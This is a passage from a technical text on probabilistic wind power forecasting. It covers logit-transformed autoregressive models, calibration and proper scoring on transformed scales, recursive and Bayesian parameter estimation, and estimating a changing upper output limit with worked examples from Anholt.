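The variance passes 2 at the nineteenth step, after 3 hours and 10 minutes, but the density hardly changes at that point. Its two peaks are only 0.3% higher than the trough, and they exist only if the median is between 0.497 and 0.503. After six hours the peaks are almost twice as high as the trough, although the middle half of the range still holds 42% of the probability. After a day the middle half holds 22%, and 46% lies within 5% of capacity of a bound.

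When y follows a random walk, the median forecast of x stays at its starting value, as in a persistence forecast, but the mean does not. For a farm at 90% of capacity, the median is 0.90 at every horizon, whereas the mean drops to about 0.84 after 3 hours and 10 minutes and to about 0.69 after a day.

The forecast distribution from the model fitted at Anholt widens faster than that of this random walk. The model's weights are 1.363 on the latest value of y and −0.370 on the one before, so it carries a little over a third of each change into the next step, and errors compound. When the model is iterated, σ² reaches 2.05 after nine steps, or an hour and a half, and passes the limit of 2.33 for ν = 1.39 at the eleventh. Pierrot and Pinson fitted and tested the model only for ten-minute forecasts, and suggested multi-step forecasts as an extension.

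### When two peaks are a fair forecast

A forecast density with two peaks can be correct for a single farm. On the logistic power curve used earlier, the logit of power is (w − c)/s, so σ equals the standard deviation of the wind-speed forecast divided by s. With s = 1.5 metres per second, σ² exceeds 2 when that standard deviation exceeds 2.1 metres per second. If the forecast wind is 10 metres per second, where the curve is steepest, a somewhat weaker wind leaves the farm nearly idle and a somewhat stronger one takes it nearly to full power. Intermediate output requires a wind speed within a narrow range. A weather front that is certain to arrive, but at an uncertain time, has a similar effect, because the farm will probably be either nearly idle or close to full power.

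The same calculation shows that the random walk is unrealistic at long horizons. Its σ² of 15.84 after a day corresponds to a wind-speed standard deviation of 6 metres per second, more than wind speed typically varies over a year. A random walk has no long-run level to return to, so its variance grows indefinitely, and it eventually predicts two peaks for any series near the middle of its range. Even a differenced logit model for the Irish total, like that of Lau and McSharry, would do this, although the total's long-run distribution has a single peak.

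Comparing the model's σ² with the variance of the transformed series y can reveal such cases. Over the long run, the variance of a series equals the average variance of correct forecasts plus the variance of their means, so the σ² of correct forecasts cannot, on average, exceed the variance of y. If the model's σ² at some horizon is larger than the variance of y over a year or more of data, the extra width comes from the model, and the second peak may too.

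Mean reversion puts a ceiling on the variance. In an AR model with a single weight θ between 0 and 1 and a step variance of v, the variance after h steps is

σ² = v(1 − θ^(2h))/(1 − θ²)

which levels off at v/(1 − θ²). With v = 0.11, this ceiling is below 2 if θ is below 0.972, so for ν = 1 the forecast then has one peak at every horizon. Such a model closes half the gap to its long-run level within about four hours. With θ = 0.95, σ² never exceeds 1.13.

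Weak mean reversion is not enough to prevent a second peak. The two weights at Anholt add up to 0.993, so that model does return to a long-run level, but its variance levels off at roughly 12, far above the limit for two peaks. This long-run variance is very sensitive to the weights and would be about 9 if they added up to 0.990, with the second weight unchanged. Such small differences in the weights are hard to estimate from ten-minute changes, so a model fitted one step ahead is a poor guide to the shape of the forecast many hours later. Imposing fast reversion just to remove the second peak would make the forecasts too narrow if the wind really does stay strong or weak for a day at a time.

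Fitting a separate model for each horizon, as Pinson's method allows, is safer. A six-hour model then predicts y directly from values at least six hours old, and its σ² comes from actual six-hour errors instead of an extrapolation. The normal distribution for y is still an assumption, and it determines whether a given σ² produces two peaks. The forecaster can test it by collecting the six-hour forecasts with a median between, say, 0.45 and 0.55 and plotting what the farm produced. If the outcomes cluster in the middle, the two peaks are an artefact, whatever the estimated variance.

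## Calibration and scores before and after mapping back

Mapping a forecast back to the original scale changes its shape and mean but not its calibration. Some scores also change, which can change the ranking of models, so a forecaster has to choose the scale on which to compare forecasts.

### Why the PIT stays the same

Let H be the predictive distribution function of y and F that of x. Because the transformation is strictly increasing,

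F(x) = P(X ≤ x) = P(Y ≤ y(x)) = H(y(x))

The left side is the PIT value of the outcome on the scale of x, and the right side is its PIT value on the scale of y. The PIT histograms on the two scales are therefore identical. For a Gaussian forecast of y, the PIT value is Φ((y − μ)/σ), so a forecaster can check calibration from the standardised errors of y before mapping the forecasts back to x.

Interval coverage is the same on both scales too. In the worked example, y is normal with mean 2 and variance 1. Suppose a forecaster has the mean right but believes σ is 0.7. The resulting 90% interval for y runs from 0.85 to 3.15 and contains only 75% of the outcomes. It maps back to an interval from 0.70 to 0.96, which stays within the bounds and has the expected skewness but still contains only 75% of the outcomes.

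Any gain in calibration must therefore come from the model for y. A Gaussian with constant variance usually fits y better than it fits x, and both the better fit and any remaining misfit carry over to x unchanged. For example, the forecasts that Shen and colleagues made with a generalised logit still tended to be too wide.

A correction based on past PIT values can fix miscalibration that remains after mapping back. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) describes the principle of replacing the forecast F with G(F), where G is the distribution function of the PIT values. In the example, 12.5% of outcomes fall below the forecaster's 5% quantile, so G(0.05) is 0.125, and the corrected forecast assigns a probability of 12.5% to values below that quantile. Here the correction restores the true distribution exactly. It has the same effect on the original and transformed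 scales.

A separate check, for marginal calibration, compares the average predictive distribution function with the share of outcomes at or below each value. Pierrot and Pinson plot the difference. With a fixed ν, mapping back stretches the horizontal axis of this plot but leaves the height of the curve unchanged at corresponding points.

### PIT values for zeros and full output

The equality F(x) = H(y(x)) also holds for forecasts with point masses, but their PIT values are not uniform even when the forecasts are correct. In the Anholt example, with a 22% probability of zero output, every observation of zero output would have a PIT value of exactly 0.22, and no outcome could have a lower one. The histogram would be empty below 0.22, with a spike at that value.

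The randomised PIT removes this artefact. It is

u = F(x⁻) + V · (F(x) − F(x⁻))

where F(x⁻) is the probability of a value strictly below x, and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Where F has no jump, the two probabilities are equal and u is the ordinary PIT value. For a standstill, u is a random number between 0 and ω₀, and for full output it is a random number between 1 − ω₁ and 1. If the forecast of 22% is correct, 22% of outcomes are zeros, and the draws spread them evenly over the lowest 22% of the histogram, which is then flat.

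The forecaster also has to clip the outcomes at the same threshold. If ε = 0.005 and a reading of 0.003 enters the formula unclipped, it lies just above the jump, and its PIT value is again exactly ω₀.

Random draws add noise, so two analysts can get slightly different histograms from the same forecasts. Averaging over all possible values of V removes this noise by spreading each standstill evenly over the bins between 0 and ω₀. For discrete data, *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) reports that removing the noise in this way makes tests of a model more powerful. With a year of ten-minute readings, the difference should be small.

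### The logarithmic score and the Jacobian term

The density of x is the density of y times dy/dx, so the logarithmic scores on the two scales differ by the logarithm of the Jacobian term:

LogS for x = LogS for y − ln(dy/dx)

This shift depends on the outcome and on ν but not on μ or σ. If two models use the same transformation, the shift cancels in the difference between their scores. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves this for any smooth one-to-one transformation and, partly for this reason, recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation.

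The shift does not cancel when the models have different values of ν. For example, suppose one model uses the logit and another uses ν = 3.2. Both forecast x = 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, and the outcome is 0.5.

| | ν = 1 | ν = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| σ on the scale of y | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic score for y | −1.38 | −0.80 |
| ln(dy/dx) | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| Logarithmic score for x | −2.77 | −2.77 |

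The forecasts of power are practically the same, and the logit model appears better by 0.58 on the scale of y only because of the units.

Residual variances have the same defect, because a larger ν stretches the whole scale of y. The mean squared error of persistence on the transformed scale is therefore lowest for the smallest ν, whatever the data. Choosing ν by this criterion would lead to the log-log transformation for every wind farm.

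Comparing a transformed model with a Gaussian model for x requires the same care. Software that fits a model to y usually reports the likelihood of y, so information criteria calculated from it, such as AIC, are also on the y scale. For the logit, dy/dx is at least 4, so omitting the Jacobian term lowers the transformed model's log-likelihood by at least ln 4, or about 1.39, per reading.

Models with point masses should also use the same ε when they are compared. An exact zero contributes −ln ω₀, which comes from a probability and needs no Jacobian term. A reading of 0.003 contributes a probability if ε = 0.005 but a density if ε = 0.001, and the two are not comparable.

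Lau and McSharry preferred the CRPS to the logarithmic score partly because a few extreme outliers can dominate the average logarithmic score, which is a sound reason. They were wrong, however, that the logarithmic score measures only sharpness. The forecaster who believes that σ is 0.7 issues sharper forecasts than one who knows that it is 1, but has an expected logarithmic score that is worse by 0.16.

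### The CRPS on the two scales

The CRPS of a forecast for y is

∫ (H(s) − 1{s ≥ y})² ds

Substituting s = y(z) turns H(s) into F(z) and ds into (dy/dz) dz, which gives

∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² · (dy/dz) dz

This is the CRPS for x with an extra factor, the derivative of the transformation. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, prove the general result: transforming forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS is equivalent to weighting its integral. The factor takes these values:

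| Output z | Weight for ν = 1 | Weight for ν = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 320 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 102 |

On the logit scale, an error when output is near 1% of capacity counts about 25 times as much as an equally large error at half output. With ν = 3.2, errors at low output count about three times as much as equally large errors near full output.

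Such weights can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the outcomes on two occasions are 0.01 and 0.50. Model A forecasts 0.02 and 0.50, and model B forecasts 0.01 and 0.55. Each forecast is a single number, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

| | Mean CRPS for x | Mean CRPS for y (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Model A is five times better in units of power, but model B is more than three times better in units of the logit.

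The ranking can even change for a single outcome. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed that have the same two-peaked shape but different centres, and then cubes the speed to represent wind power. The forecast with the better CRPS changes at a wind speed of 11.5 before cubing and at about 11.9 after. For any outcome in between, which forecast scores better depends on whether one scores speed or power. Cubing is only a rough model of a turbine, but any curved relation can have this effect.

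### Choosing the scale for a decision

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that forecasters should also score the logarithm of case numbers. Epidemics grow roughly exponentially, so an error in the logarithm measures the error in the forecast growth rate, and it also approximates a relative error. Without the logarithm, large countries and epidemic peaks dominate the average score.

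Seven models forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. Scoring these forecasts on the logarithmic scale instead of the original one mostly preserved the models' order for any single target, but considerably changed their ranking by average score. The ranking changed because the logarithm gave more weight to missed upswings from a low level and less to forecasts that overshot a peak. An ensemble of the submitted forecasts ranked first on both scales.

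The main objection to scoring on the log scale is that high case numbers matter most to public health, so they ought to dominate the score. Bosse and colleagues also acknowledge that log-scale scores become unreliable near zero. They added 1 to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest locations received the largest weight. They recommend using log-scale scores alongside ordinary ones and leave the weighting to those who use the forecasts.

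For wind power, the clipping threshold ε has the same role as the added constant. If a farm produces no power after a point forecast of 0.02, the error on the scale of x is 0.02 whatever the threshold, but on the logit scale it is 3.0 with ε = 0.001 and 0.7 with ε = 0.01.

The scale of x suits trading and reserves, because a missing megawatt-hour costs the same whether the farm was expected to be nearly idle or at half output. A trader who bids the 25% quantile can score that quantile directly by the losses from shortfalls and surpluses. The CRPS for x averages such losses over all ratios of shortfall cost to surplus cost, so it suits a comparison for many users. Power may be more expensive when the wind is calm everywhere, which would justify giving errors at low output some extra weight, but hardly 25 times as much.

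The scale of y is useful for judging how well a model follows the wind. On the logistic power curve, y is (w − c)/s, so the CRPS for y is the CRPS for wind speed divided by s. An error of 1 metre per second then counts equally at every level of output. A developer could use this score alongside the one for x to check whether the model performs as well in calm spells as in moderate winds.

Any such comparison must use the same fixed ν and ε for all models. Bosse and colleagues explain that a transformed score stays proper if the transformation does not depend on the forecast or the outcome. Scoring a model on its own scale violates this condition if the model updates its own ν. The weight grows with ν at every level of output, so such a model could improve its score just by lowering ν. Bosse and colleagues also warn against taking the logarithm of the score. In their simulation with a true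 σ of 1, the logarithm of the CRPS was best on average for a forecaster who reported a σ of 0.9.

If a decision concerns only part of the range, it is better to weight the score explicitly than to rely on the weighting implied by the logit. To score only the range above a threshold, Allen and colleagues raise any forecast value or outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then compute the ordinary CRPS. For the three-valued persistence forecast of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 with an outcome of 0.55, a threshold of 0.50 changes the forecast to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60. The score falls from 0.039 to 0.028, and this lower score is the part of the original CRPS integral above 0.50.

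### Errors that cancel across levels

Errors at different levels of output can cancel over a year, as at the farm with 88% coverage, and even a flat PIT histogram does not rule them out. For example, low forecasts may be too low and high forecasts too high, as in the Texas data. If the density of the PIT values rises linearly from 0 to 2 after low forecasts and falls linearly from 2 to 0 after high ones, and both are equally common, the pooled histogram is flat.

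In this example, even the 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of the outcomes at both levels. But after high forecasts, 9.75% of outcomes fall below the 5% quantile and only 0.25% above the 95% quantile. A grid operator who holds reserves for a 5% risk of a shortfall therefore faces almost twice that risk when the farm is expected to produce most. The correction G(F) would not help if the forecaster estimated G from all cases together, because the pooled histogram is flat and the correction would leave the forecasts unchanged.

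A conditional check reveals the error: the forecaster groups the forecasts by their median, for example below 5% of capacity, from 5 to 20% and so on, and draws a PIT histogram or reliability diagram for each group. This tests the transformation directly, since its purpose is to make one σ suit every level. If the histograms are U-shaped in the groups near the bounds and humped in the middle groups, the spread of y still depends on the level.

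Sorting forecasts by other information available when they were made tests other assumptions. Lau and McSharry looked separately at the 10% of times when output had varied most over the previous 12 hours. Their truncated normal forecasts with constant variance were too narrow at those times, so recent variability contained information that the model did not use. Sorting by variability does not show whether the forecasts are calibrated at each level of output.

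Sorting cases by outcome when evaluating forecasts is a mistake. In the worked example, a correct forecast gives a 17% probability to outputs above 0.95. If we keep only the cases where output exceeded 0.95, all the PIT values lie above 0.82, and the correct forecast looks far too low. A forecaster can improve the scores on such cases by always predicting high output. Lerch and others, cited by Allen and colleagues, call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

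Conditional calibration checks are less precise for small groups. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) uses a standard bound on this error. With probability 1 − δ, the observed distribution function of m independent PIT values differs from the true one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) at every point. At 95% confidence, the bound is 7 percentage points for 350 values and 0.9 for 22,000. Successive wind power readings depend on each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

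Formal tests of uniformity are too sensitive in large samples. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) considers them too strict in practice because they penalise slight departures from uniformity so heavily that models become hard to compare. The shape and size of the departure are more informative than whether a test rejects uniformity.

### Brier scores by threshold

The Brier score shows at which levels of output one model is better than another. For a threshold c, it is the average of

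(F(c) − 1{x ≤ c})²

over all forecasts. It measures the error in the forecast probability that output will be at or below c. As Pierrot and Pinson note, integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives the average CRPS, so a plot of the score against c shows which parts of the range contribute most.

The farm from the earlier example illustrates how the plot can be used. It spends half its time at 5% of capacity, where the true standard deviation is 0.032, and half at 50%, where it is 0.167. One model uses 0.12 throughout.

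| Threshold c | Expected Brier score, constant spread | Expected Brier score, correct spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the models perform equally well. At 0.10, the constant spread more than doubles the score, because when the forecast is 5% of capacity, it gives output only a 66% chance of being below 10%, while the true chance is 94%. At Anholt, the models with a generalised logit also had their advantage close to the bounds.

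These scores include every forecast, whatever the outcome, so they avoid the forecaster's dilemma. When the forecast is far above the threshold, both models give the event a probability near zero and the case adds almost nothing to the scores. Models' scores are comparable only at the same threshold, because they also depend on how often the event happens. Always forecasting 2% for an event that happens 2% of the time gives a score of only 0.02, while always forecasting 50% for an event that happens half the time gives 0.25.

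The Brier score at a given threshold is the same on both scales, because F(c) equals H(y(c)). Only the spacing of the thresholds changes. Outputs below 5% of capacity take up 5% of the x scale, but 29% of the logit scale with ε = 0.001. A forecaster can therefore plot the Brier scores by threshold before choosing a scale, to check whether the choice could affect the ranking. If one model has the lower Brier score at every threshold, it has the lower average CRPS on both scales.

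## Estimating the model as the wind farm and its limits change

A forecaster has to estimate the AR weights, the variance σ² and the shape parameter ν from past output. All of them can drift with the seasons. The upper limit can also change when turbines break down or the grid operator restricts the farm's output.

### A fixed data set

The model is the AR equation given earlier, applied to y instead of x, with normal errors of variance σ². If ν is known, ordinary least squares gives the weights, and the average squared error estimates σ².

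Least squares cannot find ν, because a different ν changes the scale on which it measures the errors. Pierrot and Pinson therefore maximise the likelihood, the density that the model gives to the observed values of x, which includes the Jacobian term. With the least-squares estimates inserted, the log-likelihood of n readings depends on ν alone:

ℓ(ν) = −(n/2) ln σ̂²(ν) + n ln ν − Σ ln(1 − xₜ^ν) + constant

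The first term penalises large errors on the scale of y, and the other two correct for the stretching of that scale. If all readings are close to zero, y is about ν ln x, so σ̂ grows in proportion to ν, the first two terms cancel, and the likelihood is flat in ν. It is also flat if all readings are close to full output, where ν only shifts y by a constant. Estimating ν therefore depends on comparing the errors at low, middle and high output, so data from a calm season give a poor estimate.

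No formula gives the best ν directly. Pierrot and Pinson start at ν = 1 and alternate between two steps. They compute the weights and σ² by least squares for the current ν, then improve ν by Newton's method:

ν ← ν − s · g/h

Here g and h are the first and second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood with respect to ν, and s is a step length, which the procedure shortens if a full step goes too far. The procedure converged in 11 rounds when applied to 39,450 readings from Anholt.

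Newton's method can fail if the function has several local minima. Pierrot shows that the negative log-likelihood is convex in the weights, but relies on simulations for ν. Plotting ℓ(ν) over a range of values takes little computation and helps guard against this failure.

The exact value of ν may matter little. Pinson tried values from 0.2 to 5 at Horns Rev and found that the CRPS hardly changed between 2.5 and 3.5. Shen and colleagues estimated ν for each British farm and year, and considered 1 a reasonable starting value for a large share of them. They restricted ν to the range 0.1 to 3, which would have excluded Pinson's choice of 3.2.

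### Recursive least squares

Refitting the model to all past data every ten minutes is wasteful, and it gives last year's readings as much influence as today's. Recursive least squares solves both problems. It minimises a weighted sum of squared errors in which a reading k steps old has weight λᵏ, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. Write r for the list of inputs (1, yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₚ), θ for the list of weights and e for the newest forecast error. Each new reading then requires two updates:

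R ← λR + r rᵀ

θ ← θ + R⁻¹ r e

The matrix R summarises how much information the past readings contain about each weight, and multiplying it by λ gives older readings less influence. The second line moves the weights in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. The move is smaller when R contains more information.

With a single weight and no constant, R is a single number. Suppose R is 5,000, the weight is 0.98 and the last value of y was −2. The forecast is then −1.96. If the outcome is −2.50, the error is −0.54. R becomes about 5,002, and the weight rises by (−2)(−0.54)/5,002, or about 0.0002. The weight rises because a larger one would have given a forecast closer to the outcome, but the change is tiny because this is one reading out of thousands.

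The weights λᵏ add up to 1/(1 − λ), the effective number of readings. Pinson's effective number at Horns Rev is 2,500, or about 17 days of readings. A larger number makes the estimates steadier but slower to follow changes.

Pierrot and Pinson chose λ by cross-validation at Anholt, separately for point forecasts and for predictive distributions:

| Model | λ and memory for point forecasts | λ and memory for distributions |
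|---|---|---|
| Gaussian AR for x | 0.995 (33 hours) | 0.983 (10 hours) |
| Gaussian AR for y | 0.9994 (12 days) | 0.9986 (5 days) |

Forecasting distributions requires a shorter memory, probably because σ² changes faster than the weights. The Gaussian model on the raw scale needs a much shorter one, because its variance has to follow the level of output, which can change within hours, whereas the transformation already accounts for most of the resulting change in variance. The same contrast does not appear at Horns Rev, where Pinson's raw-scale benchmark did best with 2,000 readings, almost as many as the transformed model.

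### Updating ν as well

Recursive maximum likelihood extends the idea to all parameters. Let Θ contain the weights, σ² and ν, and let h be the gradient of ln f(x) for the newest reading, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter its log density. The updates are

R ← λR + (1 − λ) h hᵀ

Θ ← Θ + (1 − λ) R⁻¹ h

The parts of h are easy to interpret. For the weights it is r e/σ², the same direction as in recursive least squares. For σ² it is (e² − σ²)/(2σ⁴), so the variance rises when the squared error exceeds it. For ν it is

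1/ν + x^ν ln x/(1 − x^ν) − (e/σ²) · ∂e/∂ν

where the first two terms come from the Jacobian term and the last from the forecast error.

Newton's method would use the second derivatives for R. Pierrot and Pinson replace them with the products h hᵀ, which are quicker to compute and keep the step pointing uphill. This replacement relies on the previous estimates being close to the best ones, so they start updating Θ only after about 100 readings. At Anholt, recursive estimation gave a smaller σ² and a larger ν than estimation from the fixed data set.

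Each update depends on the gradient at a single reading, and that gradient can be very large near a bound. Shen and colleagues found the method unstable at some farms for this reason. One precaution is to update ln σ² and ln ν, which keeps σ² and ν positive. Pierrot and Pinson did this in 2023 for their gradient methods.

### The Bayesian scheme

Shen and colleagues describe the uncertainty of the estimates themselves by probability distributions. The weights have a normal distribution with centre θ and precision R (the inverse of the covariance matrix), and 1/σ² has a gamma distribution with parameters A and B. For one new reading, their updates amount to

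R ← λR + r rᵀ/σ²

θ ← θ + R⁻¹ r e/σ²

A ← λA + ½

B ← λB + ½e²/(1 + q)

B/A estimates σ². The small positive number q accounts for the error that comes from uncertainty about the weights. Multiplying R, A and B by λ before each update widens the distributions, so the estimates can keep changing.

If σ² were constant, it would cancel from the first two lines and leave recursive least squares. When σ² varies, a reading from a turbulent spell, where σ² is large, influences the weights less than one from a steady spell.

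Updating ν is harder, because a few new readings contain little information about it and the method does not store the old ones. Shen and colleagues therefore reconstruct a small sample that stands in for the past:

1. They factorise the precision as R = k²LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix and k a scaling constant.
2. They treat L as a set of inputs and y* = Lᵀθ as the matching outcomes. A least-squares fit to this artificial sample returns exactly the current weights.
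3. They map the sample back to the scale of x with the current ν, so that they can transform it again with any other value.
4. They find the value ν̂ that minimises the squared misfit on the artificial sample, divided by 2σ², plus the negative log-likelihood of the new readings.
5. They move ν a twentieth of the way towards ν̂. If ν is 1.40 and ν̂ is 2.00, the new value is 1.43.

By construction, the AR model fits the artificial sample perfectly at the current ν, so changing ν can only worsen the fit. The sample therefore penalizes changes to ν but does not record what past readings implied about it.

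That penalty makes the method stable. Shen and colleagues tested this at one farm by randomly disturbing the fitted parameters at the end of training. Disturbing the weights reduced the improvement over persistence from 2.2% to 0.8% for recursive least squares, and to below zero for recursive maximum likelihood. Disturbing ν in the Bayesian method changed its score by only about 0.001%. But the Bayesian method used λ = 0.995, a memory of about four days of half-hourly readings, while recursive least squares used 0.9999, or about seven months. Part of the robustness may come from the disturbance fading sooner.

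### Wind direction

Once y is roughly Gaussian, the forecaster can use any extension of a linear Gaussian model. Pinson let the weights and σ² depend on wind direction, because direction determines which turbines are in the wake of others and, near a coast, how the wind behaves.

The method keeps 16 separate sets of estimates, one for each of 16 directions, and interpolates between them. A new reading updates each set with a weight

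κ = (1 − v³)³

where v is the angle between the current wind and the set's direction, divided by a bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 90 degrees, a wind 30 degrees away has a weight of 0.89 and one more than 90 degrees away has none. The updates are those of recursive least squares with κ included:

R ← (1 − (1 − λ)κ)R + κ r rᵀ

θ ← θ + κR⁻¹ r e

The modified forgetting factor keeps a set's past data from being discounted while the wind blows from other directions. With an ordinary λ, a month of westerlies would erase most of the model's information about easterlies.

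### Many farms at once

A change in the wind often reaches one farm before another. A vector autoregression uses this by forecasting each farm from the recent values of all farms:

yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here yₜ lists one transformed value per farm, eₜ lists one error per farm, and each A is a square matrix of weights. Dowell and Pinson (2015), in *Very-Short-Term Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts by Sparse Vector Autoregression*, applied this model to five-minute data from 22 farms in south-eastern Australia. With three past values per farm, separate AR models need 66 weights in total and the full vector model needs 1,452.

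Most of the 1,452 weights only add noise. Dowell and Pinson first ranked pairs of farms by how strongly their series were related after allowing for all the other farms, and kept the strongest pairs. They then ranked the individual weights by their size relative to their standard error and dropped the weakest. They chose both cut-offs with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. They kept 5 to 10% of the weights, mostly those linking neighbouring farms. The sparse model worked best when fitted to 150 days of data, compared with 60 for the AR models. The full model used 270 days, the most the computer could handle.

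Data from neighbouring farms improved the forecasts only slightly, and the gain depended on how the model updated σ². With Pinson's updates, which give less weight to errors near the bounds, the average CRPS fell from 1.843% of capacity for separate AR models to 1.801% for the sparse model. With a new, faster update of σ², the same comparison showed a fall from 1.751% to 1.745%. A wind of 10 metres per second covers only 3 kilometres in five minutes, which leaves little time for information to travel between farms.

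The new update thus helped more than the neighbours did. It replaces the constant forgetting factor for σ² by

λ* = λ − 0.4995/(1 + exp(50(0.1 − |σ̂² − e²|)))

with λ = 0.9995. Suppose σ̂² is 0.05 and an error of 0.6 occurs, so e² is 0.36. Then λ* drops to 0.50, and the new variance is the average of the two numbers, 0.205. With a constant λ it would hardly move. But even when σ̂² and e² are equal, λ* is only 0.996, which shortens the memory from 2,000 readings to about 260. Some of the gain may therefore come from a shorter memory in general and not from the reaction to sudden changes. The faster update also made the AR and sparse models less well calibrated, despite their better CRPS.

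Dowell and Pinson fixed ν at 1 because choosing it by repeated trials for each of 22 farms would have taken too long. They also forecast each farm's distribution separately. A grid operator who needs the distribution of total output must also know how the errors of different farms are related. The forecaster could draw all the farms' values from a joint normal distribution on the Gaussian scale, map each value back and add the results.

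Later work found faster ways to select the weights. The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the sum of squared errors, which sets many weights to exactly zero. *LASSO Vector Autoregression Structures for Very Short-term Wind Power Forecasting* reports better forecasts for 66 wind plants than those from AR, full vector AR and earlier sparse models. Messner and Pinson combine the lasso with continuous updating in *Online adaptive lasso estimation in vector autoregressive models*.

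None of this strictly requires the logit. Tastu and colleagues corrected forecasts for the Nysted offshore farm on the raw scale, using errors at 19 other Danish farms with weights that depended on the forecast wind direction. Their best method improved on purely local forecasts by 1.5 to 4.6% for horizons from 15 minutes to 8 hours. The wind has time to travel between farms over those horizons, which may explain why the gain was larger than the one in Australia with the faster update.

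### Upper limits that move

So far the upper limit has been 1. If the true limit changes and the forecaster knows its current value b, they can divide output by b instead of the capacity, and transform x/b. For a solar plant, b changes with the time of day and the season, and a forecaster can calculate it for a clear sky from the position of the sun. Shen and colleagues could correct the British data for the grid operator's orders because the market operator publishes the volumes.

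Often nobody has a reliable record of the upper limit. A wind farm's limit changes as new turbines start up over months and others stop for repairs. Shen and colleagues excluded 27 of their 128 farms from the main comparison because the apparent capacity varied too much. Dust can lower the limit of a solar plant in a desert. Pierrot and Pinson give an example from retail, where sales of an item cannot exceed the stock, but a large retailer may not have an accurate count of that stock.

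A series growing towards a ceiling poses a harder problem, because it has never been near its limit. When x is far below b,

ln(x/(b − x)) ≈ ln x − ln b

so b only shifts y by a constant, which the model's own constant absorbs. Take the values 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. With b = 1, the logit rises by 0.70 and then 0.71. With b = 10, it rises by 0.69 and then 0.70. Both ceilings fit almost equally well, yet they imply very different futures. The data can determine b only once growth slows. For the same reason, a wind farm's output reveals almost nothing about its upper limit during a calm week.

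### A reading above the assumed limit

With b as a parameter, the density of x is

f(x) = νφ((y − μ)/σ) / (σx(1 − (x/b)^ν)) for 0 < x < b

and zero elsewhere, where y is now the generalised logit of x/b. Suppose the current estimate of b is 0.80 and an earlier reading was 0.82. The model gives that reading a density of zero. The likelihood multiplies the densities of all readings, so it is zero as well, and its negative logarithm is infinite. A forgetting factor does not help, because infinity times any positive weight is still infinite. The estimate of b could therefore never fall below the highest output in the data, even if that output occurred long before the restriction began.

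Pierrot and Pinson replace the zero by a smooth function of the distance between the reading and the limit:

s(b) = 1/(1 + exp(x − b))

In the example, s is 0.495, so the reading adds −ln s = 0.70 to the loss instead of infinity. This amount falls as b rises, so each such reading pushes the estimate of b upwards. The same replacement applies when one of the p previous readings lies above b, since its logit is undefined.

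This extended likelihood is a practical device, not the likelihood of a full probability model, and it depends on the units. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, a reading inside the limits has an average loss of about −2.1, well below the 0.70 for a reading just above them, so minimizing the loss favours keeping readings inside. With output in per cent of capacity, the same reading would have an average loss of 2.5 inside the limits but only 2.1 if it lay two percentage points above them. Setting b too low would then reduce the loss.

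Readings below the limit can lower the estimate of b. For a farm producing a steady 0.78, with ν = 1 and σ = 0.33, the typical change between readings under the model is about σx(1 − x/b), which is 0.057 if b is 1 and 0.006 if b is 0.80. When the operator holds the farm at 80% of capacity and output barely moves, b = 0.80 therefore fits far better. But a very steady wind can produce the same pattern without any restriction.

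### Normalised gradient descent

The extended likelihood is difficult to optimise. Seen as a function of b, its negative logarithm has nearly flat plateaus far from the best value and steep cliffs close to it. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so it hardly moves on a plateau and jumps too far at a cliff. Normalised gradient descent uses only the direction of the gradient g:

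Θ ← Θ − η · g/‖g‖

Here Θ contains the weights, ln σ², ln ν and b; ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient; and every step has length η. Hazan and colleagues proved that such steps come close to the minimum of any locally quasiconvex function, which roughly means a function that has a single valley but may have plateaus and cliffs. Pierrot and Pinson assume this property based on simulations and do not prove it.

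The online version takes one step after each new reading, using the average gradient over the latest m readings. It needs no forgetting factor, because η controls how quickly old readings lose influence. With η = 0.001, b takes at least 200 readings to fall from 1 to 0.80. With η = 0.03, it can fall that far in seven, but the estimates of all parameters are noisier.

When forecasting, if any of the last p readings exceeds the estimate of b, the forecaster temporarily sets b to the highest of them plus 0.001. This keeps the transformed values of all inputs finite, although the next reading can still exceed b.

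### The simulation and the Anholt test

Pierrot and Pinson compared the online method with two others that also estimate b. One is recursive maximum likelihood with b as an extra parameter. The other refits the whole model by normalised gradient descent every 500 readings. They simulated 100 series of 12,000 readings with an AR weight of 0.9, σ² = 1, ν = 1.5 and an upper limit that rose and fell in a smooth wave. They also tested ten-minute forecasts for Anholt on 22,029 readings from April to August 2014.

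| Forecast | Average CRPS, simulation | Average CRPS, Anholt |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 5.78% | unknown |
| Persistence with recent errors | 6.28% | 1.35% |
| Recursive likelihood, b fixed at 1 | 6.04% | 1.08% |
| Recursive likelihood, b estimated | 6.04% | 1.06% |
| Refitting every 500 readings, b estimated | 5.87% | 1.43% |
| Online normalised gradient descent, b estimated | 5.81% | 0.89% |

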